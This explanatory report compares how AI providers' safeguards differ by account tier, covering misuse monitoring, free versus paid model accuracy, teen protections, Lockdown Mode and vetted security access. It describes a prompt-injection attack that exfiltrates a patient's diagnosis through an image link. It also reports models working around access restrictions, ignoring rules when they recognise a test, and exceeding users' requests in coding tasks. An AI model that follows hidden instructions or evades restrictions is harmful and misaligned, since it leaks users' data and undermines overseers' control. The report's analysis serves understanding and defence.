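Both systems create records that a ZDR customer did not have before. ZDR protected customers from the New York Times preservation order, but a bank that adopts EFS or PSP will have an archive of its employees' prompts. Someone who sues the bank could ask a court for that archive, though the bank would at least know about the demand and could contest it.

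### Can customers investigate themselves?

Customers can often investigate possible misuse better than the provider can. If an alert suggests that someone at a pharmaceutical company is asking about dangerous viruses, the company can check whether she works in its vaccine laboratory. An outside reviewer who reads only her prompts might not be able to tell.

A customer also has good reason to investigate when someone has stolen its credentials or its own AI agent has gone beyond its instructions. The system works much less well when the customer itself is misusing the AI, because a fraudulent company would ignore an alert about its own activity. OpenAI's limited signal offers some protection in this case, because OpenAI can act even if the customer does nothing. Vetting customers before they get access also helps.

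Security teams at regulated firms now have to staff the alert queue themselves, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Smaller organisations may struggle to do this. A large bank already has people who monitor its systems for insider threats, but a company with 20 employees may have nobody to read the alerts.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, made a similar point about PSP in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), arguing that ZDR shifts the burden of investigation to the customer rather than removing it. In his view, Anthropic's original rule was meant to give the company enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold only the alert. With EFS, Anthropic has since moved much closer to OpenAI's position.

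False alarms may be the hardest problem. In the earlier calculation, 977 of the 987 flagged accounts were innocent. A reviewer who could read the conversations might clear most of them quickly, but under ZDR, OpenAI's staff would see only something like "biological, high severity". A research hospital flagged by mistake could then have to choose between sharing confidential work to clear itself and accepting a restriction on its account.

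How often this will happen depends on how accurate the systems are. The most useful figures would be the share of alerts that are false and the share of enforcement decisions that customers overturn on appeal. The first figure would be reliable only if customers reported the results of their investigations, because the provider can't see which alerts were mistakes.

Customers may also want to check that the provider's staff really can't read their data. Encrypting the stored copy isn't enough, because the automated systems still have to process readable text. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, proposes tools including confidential computing, which isolates data in protected hardware during processing, and remote attestation, which lets an outsider verify what software a server is running. These would give customers stronger evidence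 than a written promise.

Tetali lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the remaining challenges. Updates are difficult because a provider has to change its monitoring software often to keep up with new kinds of misuse, and each change means the customer's earlier check no longer applies.

### How much less does the provider see?

Providers see nearly as much of a typical business customer's activity as they do of a consumer's. OpenAI, for example, keeps records of both API traffic and Enterprise chats by default. Companies therefore can't generally pay to avoid monitoring.

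Providers monitor ZDR customers less, but they still monitor them. Anthropic states that its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems apply to customers who have the temporary exception for Fable. A request that is clearly dangerous on its own should get the same response with or without ZDR.

That statement describes how the safeguards should work, but they have sometimes failed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic had not considered that the platforms where contractors rate its models could be a source of risk. A few contractors also exploited a flaw to get an API key that, for about two weeks, gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the classifiers that block biological misuse. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90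 minutes. The failures involved contractors, not business customers, but they show that safeguards can be missing from a part of the system that nobody thought to check.

Under its rules for custom versions of ChatGPT, known as GPTs, OpenAI also sees less of what happens inside an organisation. If someone publishes a GPT to everyone, OpenAI may have an outside company review it whenever OpenAI thinks it could break the rules. If a GPT is private to an individual or workspace, the customer has to start the outside review, for example by reporting the GPT, according to OpenAI's list of outside companies that handle customers' data. OpenAI's automated checks may still pick up conversations with private GPTs.

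An employee may still be monitored more closely than someone with a free account. Her employer can often read her conversations, and with EFS it also gets alerts about patterns in them. Only the provider can read a free user's conversations. For the employee, ZDR mainly shifts monitoring from the provider to the employer.

It can also be reasonable to monitor some businesses less, because the provider knows who they are and has approved them for ZDR, whereas people can use ChatGPT without creating an account. If only 1 in a million approved accounts belonged to a misuser, the ten suspicious requests in the earlier example would raise the chance of misuse to 0.1%, and nearly all the alerts would be false. But this reasoning holds only if the people using the account are the ones the provider approved. Vetting does little to reduce the risk from stolen credentials, and a developer with ZDR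 may be serving thousands of strangers through its own app.

### What misuse reports leave out

The companies' reports on misuse might offer some evidence of which tiers misusers prefer. In its threat intelligence report of September 2026, Anthropic (2026) described cases from December 2025 to August 2026. They covered seven areas, including cyberattacks, surveillance, influence campaigns and fraud, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Anthropic banned the accounts involved and shared information with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

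One of the operations targeted about 50 organisations. Pogorelec reports that an AI agent passed tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. This supports the case for examining requests together, since a system that checked each one separately would have had much less evidence.

Anthropic names the models involved in the cases, which were Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. All three are available both in the Claude app and through the API, so readers can't tell from the model names whether the accounts were free, paid or commercial, or whether misuse is more common among free users or businesses.

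Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. The Next Web reports only one case of any kind on those models, which involved distillation (training another model on their answers). The safeguards on these models may be working, but Fable 5 was available for less than three of the nine months the report covers, and misusers may have stayed with models they already knew.

A more basic problem is that a report can include only the misuse that the provider noticed. If ZDR makes some misuse harder to detect, the figures will understate misuse by ZDR customers. A low number of cases could therefore mean either little misuse or poor detection.

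Providers could test which explanation is right on traffic they already store. They could run their detection systems on the same conversations twice, first checking each request separately and then checking 30 days of requests together. The confirmed cases that only the second method found would show how much misuse ordinary zero data retention hides. If providers also published confirmed cases per million requests for each tier and storage arrangement, customers could judge whether a 30-day rule is worth the loss of privacy.

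## Do paying users get a more reliable model?

Misuse monitoring protects people from a small number of bad actors, but most users are more likely to be harmed by a wrong answer. The risk of getting one depends partly on which model they use.

ChatGPT's paying users get a larger model than its free users. In OpenAI's own tests, the larger model makes fewer factual errors and gives better health answers, but the two models are about equally good at refusing harmful requests. These results may not hold for other assistants. In May 2026, for instance, ChatGPT's free and paying users shared a default model, while Anthropic reserved Claude Opus 4.7 for paying users, according to NDTV.

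### The models behind each ChatGPT plan

OpenAI makes its models in several sizes. In the GPT-5.6 family, Luna is the smallest and cheapest, Terra is in the middle and Sol is the strongest. GPT-6 also has Astra, which an OpenAI spokesperson described as a very large model (Notebookcheck, 2026). Users on some plans can also choose how long the model thinks before it answers.

The table shows the models available for ordinary chats in early December 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. The Business allowances come from OpenAI's page for that plan.

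| ChatGPT plan | Usual model | Thinking | GPT-6 Pro, which runs on Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, Go | GPT-5.6 Luna | A Think button, same model | No |
| Plus | GPT-6 Sol, moving to GPT-6.2 | Medium or High | No |
| Pro | GPT-6 Sol, moving to GPT-6.2 | Up to Extra High | Yes, with a weekly limit |
| Business | GPT-6 Sol, moving to GPT-6.2 | Up to Extra High | 15 messages a month on a standard seat, 50 a week on a premium one |
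| Enterprise | GPT-6 Sol, moving to GPT-6.2 | Up to Extra High | Yes, if the workspace allows it |

A Go subscriber pays $8 a month and gets the same chat model as a Free user. Text chats are now unlimited on both plans, so the fee mostly buys more use of other tools. Free accounts use a smaller voice model by default, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026), and in September OpenAI (2026) moved Go subscribers to the smaller model too. Plus subscribers get up to three hours a day with the full voice model.

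OpenAI's pages are inconsistent about which model free users have. On 7 October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced that Free and Go users would start getting GPT-6 Luna the next day, and 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026) reported the rollout as it began. Two months later, OpenAI's help page on models and its *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* named GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI may have paused or reversed the change, or left old text on its pages.

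Free and paid users only recently began getting different default models in ChatGPT. Previously, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a quick model called GPT-5.5 Instant was the default for everyone who signed in. Free users could send it only a limited number of messages every five hours, and paying users could switch to a slower, stronger version. In August, OpenAI gave free users a smaller model than Plus subscribers but removed the limit on text chats. Free users who often reached the old limit were probably better off with this change.

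Paying users can still lose a model they like. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-5.6 on 23 December and make GPT-6.2 Sol the default, according to Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026). Blake reports in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) that fans of the old model consider its replacement inferior.

### When an allowance runs out

Free users can still reach limits on file uploads, image creation and data analysis. ChatGPT then shows when they can try again.

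Reaching a message limit also used to affect the quality of ordinary answers. In mid-2026, Plus and Go subscribers could send GPT-5.5 Instant 160 messages every three hours. After that, ChatGPT switched them to a "mini" model until the limit reset, a practice known as fallback. Someone working through a long tax question could therefore have received some of the advice from a weaker model.

In July, OpenAI replaced this mini model with a newer one that it said made fewer factual errors, according to Collab365's *OpenAI swaps hidden fallback model in ChatGPT*. Users couldn't select the model. Collab365 also reports that heavy users had noticed that answers got worse without warning once they passed their limit.

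In text chats, fallback to another model now mainly affects paying users. If a Plus subscriber uses up her thinking allowance, ChatGPT may continue with another model. On the $200 Pro plan, ChatGPT automatically switches from GPT-6 Pro to GPT-5.6 with medium thinking when a user reaches the weekly limit. OpenAI says that ChatGPT shows when an allowance resets if that information is available, but OpenAI doesn't promise to label each answer with the model that produced it.

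ChatGPT can also automatically adjust how much thinking a question gets. GPT-5.5 Instant could pass a hard question to the slower Thinking model, and ChatGPT didn't always show the switch if the thinking was brief. The missing notice did little harm because the user got a better answer.

Free users have had less of this help. Gizbot's *OpenAI Reportedly Shifts Free and Go ChatGPT Tiers to Cheaper AI Model* reported that OpenAI turned off automatic upgrades to its reasoning models for Free and Go users when GPT-5.2 Instant was their default. They can now press the Think button, but they have to realise they need it. A person who asks whether she can take two medicines together may assume the question is simple. In Business accounts, the Higher intelligence setting can make ChatGPT add thinking automatically. Enterprise administrators may also control automatic selection, according to OpenAI.

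### How much of a conversation the model can use

A model's context window is the most text it can take into account at once. Companies measure it in tokens, which are pieces of words. In English, 1,000 tokens are roughly 750 words.

In mid-2026, the context window for quick answers was 16,000 tokens on Free, 32,000 on Plus and Business, and 128,000 on Pro and Enterprise. Paying users who chose the slower Thinking model got at least 256,000. OpenAI's pricing page listed a higher figure for Free, 27,000 tokens, but with room for only about 12 pages of the user's own text, because OpenAI's instructions, the user's saved memories and the model's working take up the rest. These figures are for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI may have changed them since.

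The window can matter for safety because people mention important things early in a conversation. When a chat is full, a free user can continue in a new one, sometimes with an automatic summary of the old one. OpenAI warns that the summary may leave out an earlier instruction or the exact wording of something the user wrote. If a patient mentioned a penicillin allergy in her first message, the summary could omit it, and ChatGPT might then discuss antibiotics as though she had no allergy. She may be able to stay in the original chat by upgrading, or she can repeat the allergy in the new chat for free, but only if she knows that ChatGPT may have lost it.

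### Factual errors per 1,000 answers

The best available comparison of Luna and Sol is in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card (the safety report that a company publishes with a model). It covers the versions that went to free and paying users in August.

OpenAI measured factual errors on three sets of prompts. The first came from ChatGPT conversations that depended heavily on facts, and the second from conversations in which users had reported a factual mistake by an earlier model. The third contained difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A language model with access to the web checked the answers.

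Luna and Sol both made fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant. On medical, legal and financial prompts, answers with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with Luna and 68% less common with Sol, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). The announcement doesn't give the old error rate, so a figure per 1,000 answers needs an assumption. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 answers from GPT-5.5 Instant contained an error:

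Luna: 100 × (1 − 0.62) = 38 answers with an error

Sol: 100 × (1 − 0.68) = 32 answers with an error

A paying user would then get 6 fewer faulty answers in every 1,000. If the old rate was 300 in 1,000, she would get 18 fewer. Someone who asks one such question a day would avoid between two and seven faulty answers a year.

The gap was wider on the other two sets, where Luna reduced errors by roughly 30% and Sol by roughly 60%. This is a little surprising, since a small model might be expected to struggle most with medicine and law. OpenAI doesn't explain the pattern, but it may have worked harder on medicine and law when it trained Luna. If the result holds in ordinary use, free users lose more accuracy on everyday factual questions than on those where mistakes are most dangerous.

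OpenAI chose prompts that its models were likely to get wrong, so most answers should contain fewer errors than these. The comparison also leaves out much of what a subscription offers. Plus subscribers can ask Sol to think for longer, and free users can do the same with Luna. Either choice could change the gap between the two models.

The gap may also have grown since August. 华尔街见闻 reports that both GPT-6 models were more accurate than their GPT-5.6 counterparts on almost every measure OpenAI used. If free users are still on GPT-5.6 Luna, their model is now a generation older than paying users' models as well as smaller.

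### Health answers

OpenAI tests health answers with HealthBench, which gives an answer points for each criterion it meets. Longer answers have more chances to earn points, so OpenAI subtracts points from answers longer than 2,000 characters and adds points to shorter ones. The table shows the adjusted scores out of 100.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous default | Luna (free) | Sol (paid) |
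|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 51.4 | 53.3 | 55.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 22.9 | 28.7 | 31.4 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.7 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 38.4 | 44.1 | 54.0 |

Sol scores higher than Luna on every test. The gap is less than three points on the first three tests but almost 10 on HealthBench Professional, which covers questions that clinicians ask. Using a free account probably makes little difference to a patient who wants a letter explained, but it may matter a good deal more to a nurse checking a treatment plan.

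Luna also did better on all four tests than GPT-5.5 Instant, which had been the default for Plus subscribers too. In June, Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements* reported that doctors had rated the older model's answers above physicians' answers on accuracy, completeness and other criteria. OpenAI published that result about its own product, and a good written answer is only part of what a doctor provides. But it suggests that the free model's health advice is useful, even though the paid model's is better.

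The October models give much longer answers. On HealthBench Professional, Luna's average answer grew from 2,920 to 5,289 characters, and Sol's from 2,894 to 4,360. Under the August scoring rule, answers this long would lower Luna's score by nearly 10 points and Sol's by about 7. A worried patient would also have to find the important sentence in a much longer answer.

### Harmful requests and hidden instructions

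The August card also compares how often the models produce content that breaks OpenAI's rules. OpenAI took difficult examples from real use, including many that its existing models had handled badly. It tested the models without ChatGPT's extra filters and at their lowest thinking setting, because most people use that setting. The table converts the scores into rule-breaking answers per 1,000 of these difficult prompts.

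| Subject | Luna (free) | Sol (paid) |
|---|---|---|
| Violent illegal acts | 43 | 41 |
| Non-violent illegal acts | 10 | 3 |
| Extremism | 75 | 94 |
| Hate | 35 | 18 |
| Self-harm | 68 | 66 |
| Gore | 135 | 235 |
| Sexual content | 26 | 86 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 34 | 78 |

Luna and Sol each do better on four of the eight subjects. Some of the differences are probably noise, because at least two of the tests seem to have been small. The extremism scores for all six models in OpenAI's table are consistent with a set of 53 prompts, of which Luna would have failed four and Sol five. The hate scores are consistent with a set of 57, of which Luna would have failed two and Sol one. A single answer could therefore account for the gap between free and paid on each of these two tests.

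The paid model did worse on gore and sexual content, and these differences look more solid. OpenAI found that Sol did worse than the previous default on both subjects by more than chance would explain. OpenAI applies an additional filter to stop graphic erotic content from reaching ChatGPT users, so the results are a poor guide to what people see in the app. But the results don't support the idea that a cheaper model is generally less safe.

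Luna and Sol also did about as well as recent models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In October, both GPT-6 models did better than GPT-5.6 Sol against attackers who adapted their approach during a conversation. If free users did receive GPT-6 Luna then, their model was harder to jailbreak than the one subscribers had used the day before.

Small or fast models haven't always improved along with larger, slower ones. In its December 2025 system card, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessor, while GPT-5.2 Instant, the default for Free and Go users, did worse than the previous Instant model. OpenAI attributed some of the failures to its grading and the rest to a real decline on requests about illegal activity.

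A different kind of attack hides instructions in an email or web page to make the model obey them instead of the user. When OpenAI hid instructions in data from connected apps, Sol resisted every attack. The card gives no separate score for Luna, but OpenAI says it matched earlier Instant models, which scored at least 99.8%.

A related test in October checked whether a user could talk either model out of its standing instructions. GPT-6 Sol kept to them 99.99% of the time and GPT-6 Luna 99.79%, or 0.1 and 2.1 failures per 1,000 attempts. Both failure rates are very low, but a determined attacker can try many times. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 of them would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once against Sol and an 88% chance against Luna. This may matter more to a company that builds a product on Luna than to someone chatting with it.

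People also need a model that tells them when they are wrong. OpenAI says it tuned Sol to offer a correction when agreeing wouldn't be useful. It doesn't say this about Luna in the same announcement, and the August card has no section on agreement with mistaken users. So OpenAI's figures don't show whether paying users get a more candid model. A good test would be to ask both models the same factual questions, have a simulated user confidently object to the correct answers, and count how often each model gives in.

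### When the stronger model carries more risk

A model that is better at completing tasks can also be better at getting around obstacles people put there on purpose. In October, OpenAI tested how its models responded to restrictions on their access. GPT-6 Sol worked around the restriction in 28% of cases and GPT-6 Luna in 15.9%, both lower rates than GPT-5.6's. OpenAI also warned that the models increasingly recognise tests and sometimes use that as a reason to ignore a rule, so the percentages may not match their behaviour in real use.

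Subscribers are also more likely to give a model the chance to do this kind of damage. An assistant that edits files or uses a browser has many more restrictions to work around than one that only answers questions. OpenAI reported in July that, in programming tasks, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's request, though it still did so rarely. Plus subscribers can use GPT-6 Astra for programming and longer tasks, but not in ordinary chats. Astra has a higher official danger rating than Sol or Luna.

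Free users still face some of these risks with a smaller model. OpenAI rates Luna and Sol as "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical capability, and applies the same safeguards to both models.

New models can also get worse in ways that affect free users. According to NDTV, free users got GPT-5.5 Instant only weeks after subscribers got GPT-5.5, and under OpenAI's October schedule they got GPT-6 a day after subscribers. One of OpenAI's tests for under-18s checks whether a model encourages teenagers to depend on it emotionally. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.927 on this test and GPT-6 Luna scored 0.734, so failures rose from 73 to 266 per 1,000 difficult prompts. Free users who got GPT-6 Luna early would have had a model that was more accurate but did worse on this test.

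### Testing accounts instead of models

OpenAI's figures compare models, but a user's experience also depends on ChatGPT's filters, search, memory and standing instructions. Tests through the API leave out most of these and may even use a different model. OpenAI made the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol available only in ChatGPT's ordinary chats, so a researcher who tested "GPT-5.6 Sol" through the API would not have tested the version Plus subscribers were using.

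General rankings have a similar limitation. 凤凰网's *一觉醒来，面向12亿用户GPT-6直接免费，OpenAI成“豆包”了* (2026) cites one that put GPT-6 Luna behind two other small models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, while GPT-6 Sol scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. The ranking is useful for comparing the models' overall ability, but it doesn't measure how often a free ChatGPT account gives someone bad advice.

To measure whether paying users get more reliable answers, researchers would need to ask the same questions through real Free, Plus and Business accounts on the same day. They would have to start a new chat each time, switch off memory, and hide the account type from the graders. They should also test long conversations and accounts that have passed a limit, because context windows and fallback don't affect a single question in a fresh account.

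Such a study might have to be large. If the true error rates on medical and legal questions were 38 and 32 per 1,000, researchers would need about 15,000 answers from each tier to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If the rates on everyday facts were 70 and 40 per 1,000, about 900 answers from each tier would be enough. An outside team could therefore check the larger gap on everyday facts on a fairly small budget, but OpenAI is much better placed to measure the smaller gap on medical and legal questions because it already grades answers automatically.

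## Which safeguards depend on the tier?

ChatGPT's free and paying users get different models, but largely the same rules, filters and protections for teenagers. Organisations get more tools for controlling accounts and data, and have sometimes received new protections months before individuals. OpenAI and Anthropic also relax some safeguards for specialists in security and biology, who need the company's approval as well as a paid account.

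### Rules and filters for everyone

The rules against harmful use vary little by tier, probably because a dangerous answer can hurt people who have never used the product, whatever the user paid. Anthropic applies its usage policy and real-time safety classifiers to all traffic on its most capable models. OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks work in both ChatGPT and the API. When they flag a request, a ChatGPT user may see a message saying that OpenAI has passed it to another model, while a developer's software may receive an error.

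OpenAI's main protections for teenagers are also free. It made parental controls available to all ChatGPT users in September 2025. In July 2026 it began alerting parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity, according to an update to *家長控制簡介* (2025), the Chinese version of its parental controls announcement.

Once a parent links her account to her child's, she can turn off voice, image generation, memory or model training, and block ChatGPT during "quiet hours". In late November 2026, model training was on by default for linked teenagers and quiet hours were off, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*.

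Parents can't read their teenager's conversations. OpenAI may notify them if trained reviewers find a serious risk of self-harm or signs of an eating disorder, but it doesn't include the transcript. The teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, and OpenAI then tells the parents. Parental controls therefore work best when the teenager has agreed to them.

Many parents will never link an account, so OpenAI also estimates the ages of users on ChatGPT's consumer plans, as it announced in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The system considers signals such as the topics someone discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long their account has existed. Since August, OpenAI has automatically placed anyone it believes to be under 18 in a separate version, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). This version has extra protections around self-harm, eating disorders,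 violence and sexual content, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

The system will misclassify some teenagers and some adults. Suppose 100,000 of a million accounts belong to teenagers, and the system catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of adults. It would miss 10,000 teenagers and put 45,000 adults in the teen version, so a third of the accounts there would belong to adults.

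An adult who wants to leave the teen version of ChatGPT has to prove her age, even if she pays for Pro. She does this by giving a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside company. Persona deletes these within seven days and doesn't pass them to OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

*Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that some child safety experts think OpenAI must first prove it can be trusted. Real figures on how many teenagers it misses and how many adults it mistakes for teenagers would help it do so.

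### Conversations about suicide and distress

In September 2025, OpenAI also changed how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. When a conversation turns to sensitive or emotional topics, ChatGPT may switch to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting parental controls starting today* reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced the change for all users.

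OpenAI then improved the default model too. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the new version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version.

Automated graders produced those scores, and such answers are hard to judge. Even clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time when they rated the model's replies. The test also didn't measure what happened to the people who wrote to the model.

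In OpenAI's August 2026 tests, the free and paid models did about equally well on self-harm prompts. Even a small gap between tiers would matter. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the same share of a billion weekly users would be 1.5 million people.

Adults can also choose a Trusted Contact, someone OpenAI may notify if ChatGPT identifies a serious concern involving suicide.

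### Signed-out users and other companies' apps

Several of these protections depend on having a ChatGPT account. If a parent sets quiet hours from 10 p.m., her son could probably get around them by opening ChatGPT in another browser without signing in. Age prediction also has much less data to use if he has no account history.

A company that builds a homework app on the API has to supply these protections itself. It must decide how to check ages, whether to contact parents and what to do when a child mentions suicide. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation tool that scores text for self-harm and other harmful content, but the app has to call the tool and act on the result.

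| Safeguard | Signed-in ChatGPT user | Signed-out ChatGPT user | Another company's app using the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage rules and basic misuse filters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Switching models when a user is distressed | Yes | Announced for all users | Up to the developer |
| Parental controls | If the family links accounts | No | Up to the developer |
| Age prediction | On consumer plans | Designed for accounts | Up to the developer |
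| Trusted Contact | For adults who choose one | No | Up to the developer |

Commercial accounts may also lack some safeguards. OpenAI announced age prediction for consumer plans, so a 17-year-old apprentice with a Business seat may depend on her employer's judgment instead.

### What organisations get

Single sign-on lets employees open an AI assistant with their usual work login, and lets the company close a departing employee's access to all its software at once. Audit logs record what people did with their accounts, which helps security teams trace leaks. OpenAI lists audit logs and role-based access among its enterprise controls in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). Older software companies often charged extra for single sign-on and audit logs, but OpenAI included single sign-on in ChatGPT Business in late 2025.

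Larger customers still get finer controls. For example, Anthropic can approve a company to use Claude for sensitive security work. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an Enterprise administrator can limit this access to certain roles, but on a Team plan it applies to every user. A small firm on a Team plan therefore can't limit the access to its security engineer.

Individuals rarely need these tools, because nobody else manages their accounts, but they need protection from account theft. OpenAI's Advanced Account Security, available for personal accounts, requires two secure sign-in methods, such as a passkey and a physical security key. Support staff can't bypass it, so a user who loses all her keys and recovery codes may lose the account permanently. Enterprise-managed accounts can't use it and have to rely on the organisation's own login system.

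Some commercial customers can also hold their own encryption keys. A bank, for example, can make its stored conversations unreadable by withdrawing its key, even if the provider still has copies. Holding the key doesn't hide a conversation from the provider's systems while the model is answering.

Health-data agreements are also for organisations. A hospital that signs one with Anthropic can use the company's most capable models only in certain configurations. Individuals can connect their own health data to ChatGPT's Health feature without such an agreement. The feature is on by default for eligible teenagers, though a parent with a linked account can turn it off and delete the synced data.

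Commercial customers also get copyright indemnities, which are promises to defend a customer if someone sues it over the service or its output. Suppose an illustrator sues over a ChatGPT picture in a children's book. A publisher with an Enterprise account could ask OpenAI to defend it, while a Plus subscriber who published the book herself would have to hire her own lawyer. These promises usually have exceptions, for example if the customer knew the picture copied someone's work.

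### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI gave Lockdown Mode to organisations first and to individuals later. It reduces the risk from prompt injection, an attack that uses instructions hidden in web pages and files.

Suppose a patient pastes her doctor's letter into ChatGPT and asks it to look up the clinic. An attacker has hidden instructions in one of the pages it opens, directing it to load an image from a web address that includes her diagnosis. If ChatGPT follows them, the request sends the diagnosis to the attacker's server.

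OpenAI trains its models to ignore such instructions, but training can't guarantee that they always will. Lockdown Mode instead cuts off many of the routes by which data could leave. ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so the request in this example would never reach the attacker. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting also:

- turns off deep research and agent mode
- stops ChatGPT from retrieving images from the web, and may stop it from showing images in ordinary answers
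- prevents ChatGPT from downloading files
- stops code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace, from connecting to the internet
- blocks risky live connections to other services on personal and self-serve Business accounts

With Lockdown Mode on, a hidden instruction in an uploaded file could still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer. The setting also doesn't change memory, model training or Codex's network access. A programmer who turns it on might wrongly assume that it protects her coding sessions.

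OpenAI launched Lockdown Mode on 13 February 2026 for Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers accounts. On 4 June, it began extending the feature to personal accounts and small teams on Business. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* lists Free, Go, Plus and Pro among the included plans. By early December, OpenAI described the feature as available to "eligible" personal accounts, so some people may still not have it.

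At launch, OpenAI said that most users didn't need the setting and that it was meant for people such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. That is a fair reason to leave it off by default but a weak one for withholding it from individuals, since a journalist with a Plus account may face attackers as determined as those who target a company director. OpenAI may have wanted to test the setting with administrators who could report problems, though it didn't say so.

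Eligible Free users can now turn on Lockdown Mode in their own settings. This gives them one advantage over Enterprise employees, who need an administrator to assign them a special role.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable widely, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards added, and organisations can apply for Mythos. Version 5.2 of each costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). A customer therefore can't get Mythos by paying more.

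When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, separate classifiers checked requests for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a rival model on Fable's answers. If a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and Anthropic told the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who could find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around these safeguards on almost any request. None of them found one in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. An outside partner also sent Fable harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, some of them using 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable answered none.

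The safeguards also caught many harmless requests. At first, Fable passed most biology and chemistry questions to Opus, a weaker model, so even a student's exam revision question could have been redirected. In August, Anthropic reduced the biology blocks by about 85% but kept those on risky fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that blocks fell by 55% in early tests of Fable 5.2. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as strong as the old ones, which would mean that many of the earlier blocks did little for safety.

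Approval for Mythos removes only some safeguards. Under the June plan, security organisations would get a version without the cyber safeguards, while approved biologists would get one that keeps the cyber safeguards but not the biology and chemistry ones.

Anthropic now has three levels of access for security work. Each includes Mythos 5.2, and members generally have to let Anthropic store their data.

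| Level | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals with a paid plan or API account | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Organisations with Enterprise or the API | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
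| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on power grids or bank transfer systems | Organisations with Enterprise or the API | 25 | None; the US government helps review applications |

An independent researcher with a Pro subscription can therefore apply to use Mythos for defensive work. Someone on the Free plan can't apply, but could open an API account and pay by usage. Even at the highest level, Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

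### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In April OpenAI planned to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios's *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to checking who uses them.

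The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products. In August, OpenAI added two levels, Blue and Red, as SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware. Red is for authorised security assessments and vulnerability research, and only organisations can apply for it.

The levels also differ in the models they cover. This was the position on 30 November 2026, according to OpenAI.

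| Model | Ordinary user | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and older supported models | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol and Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
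| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

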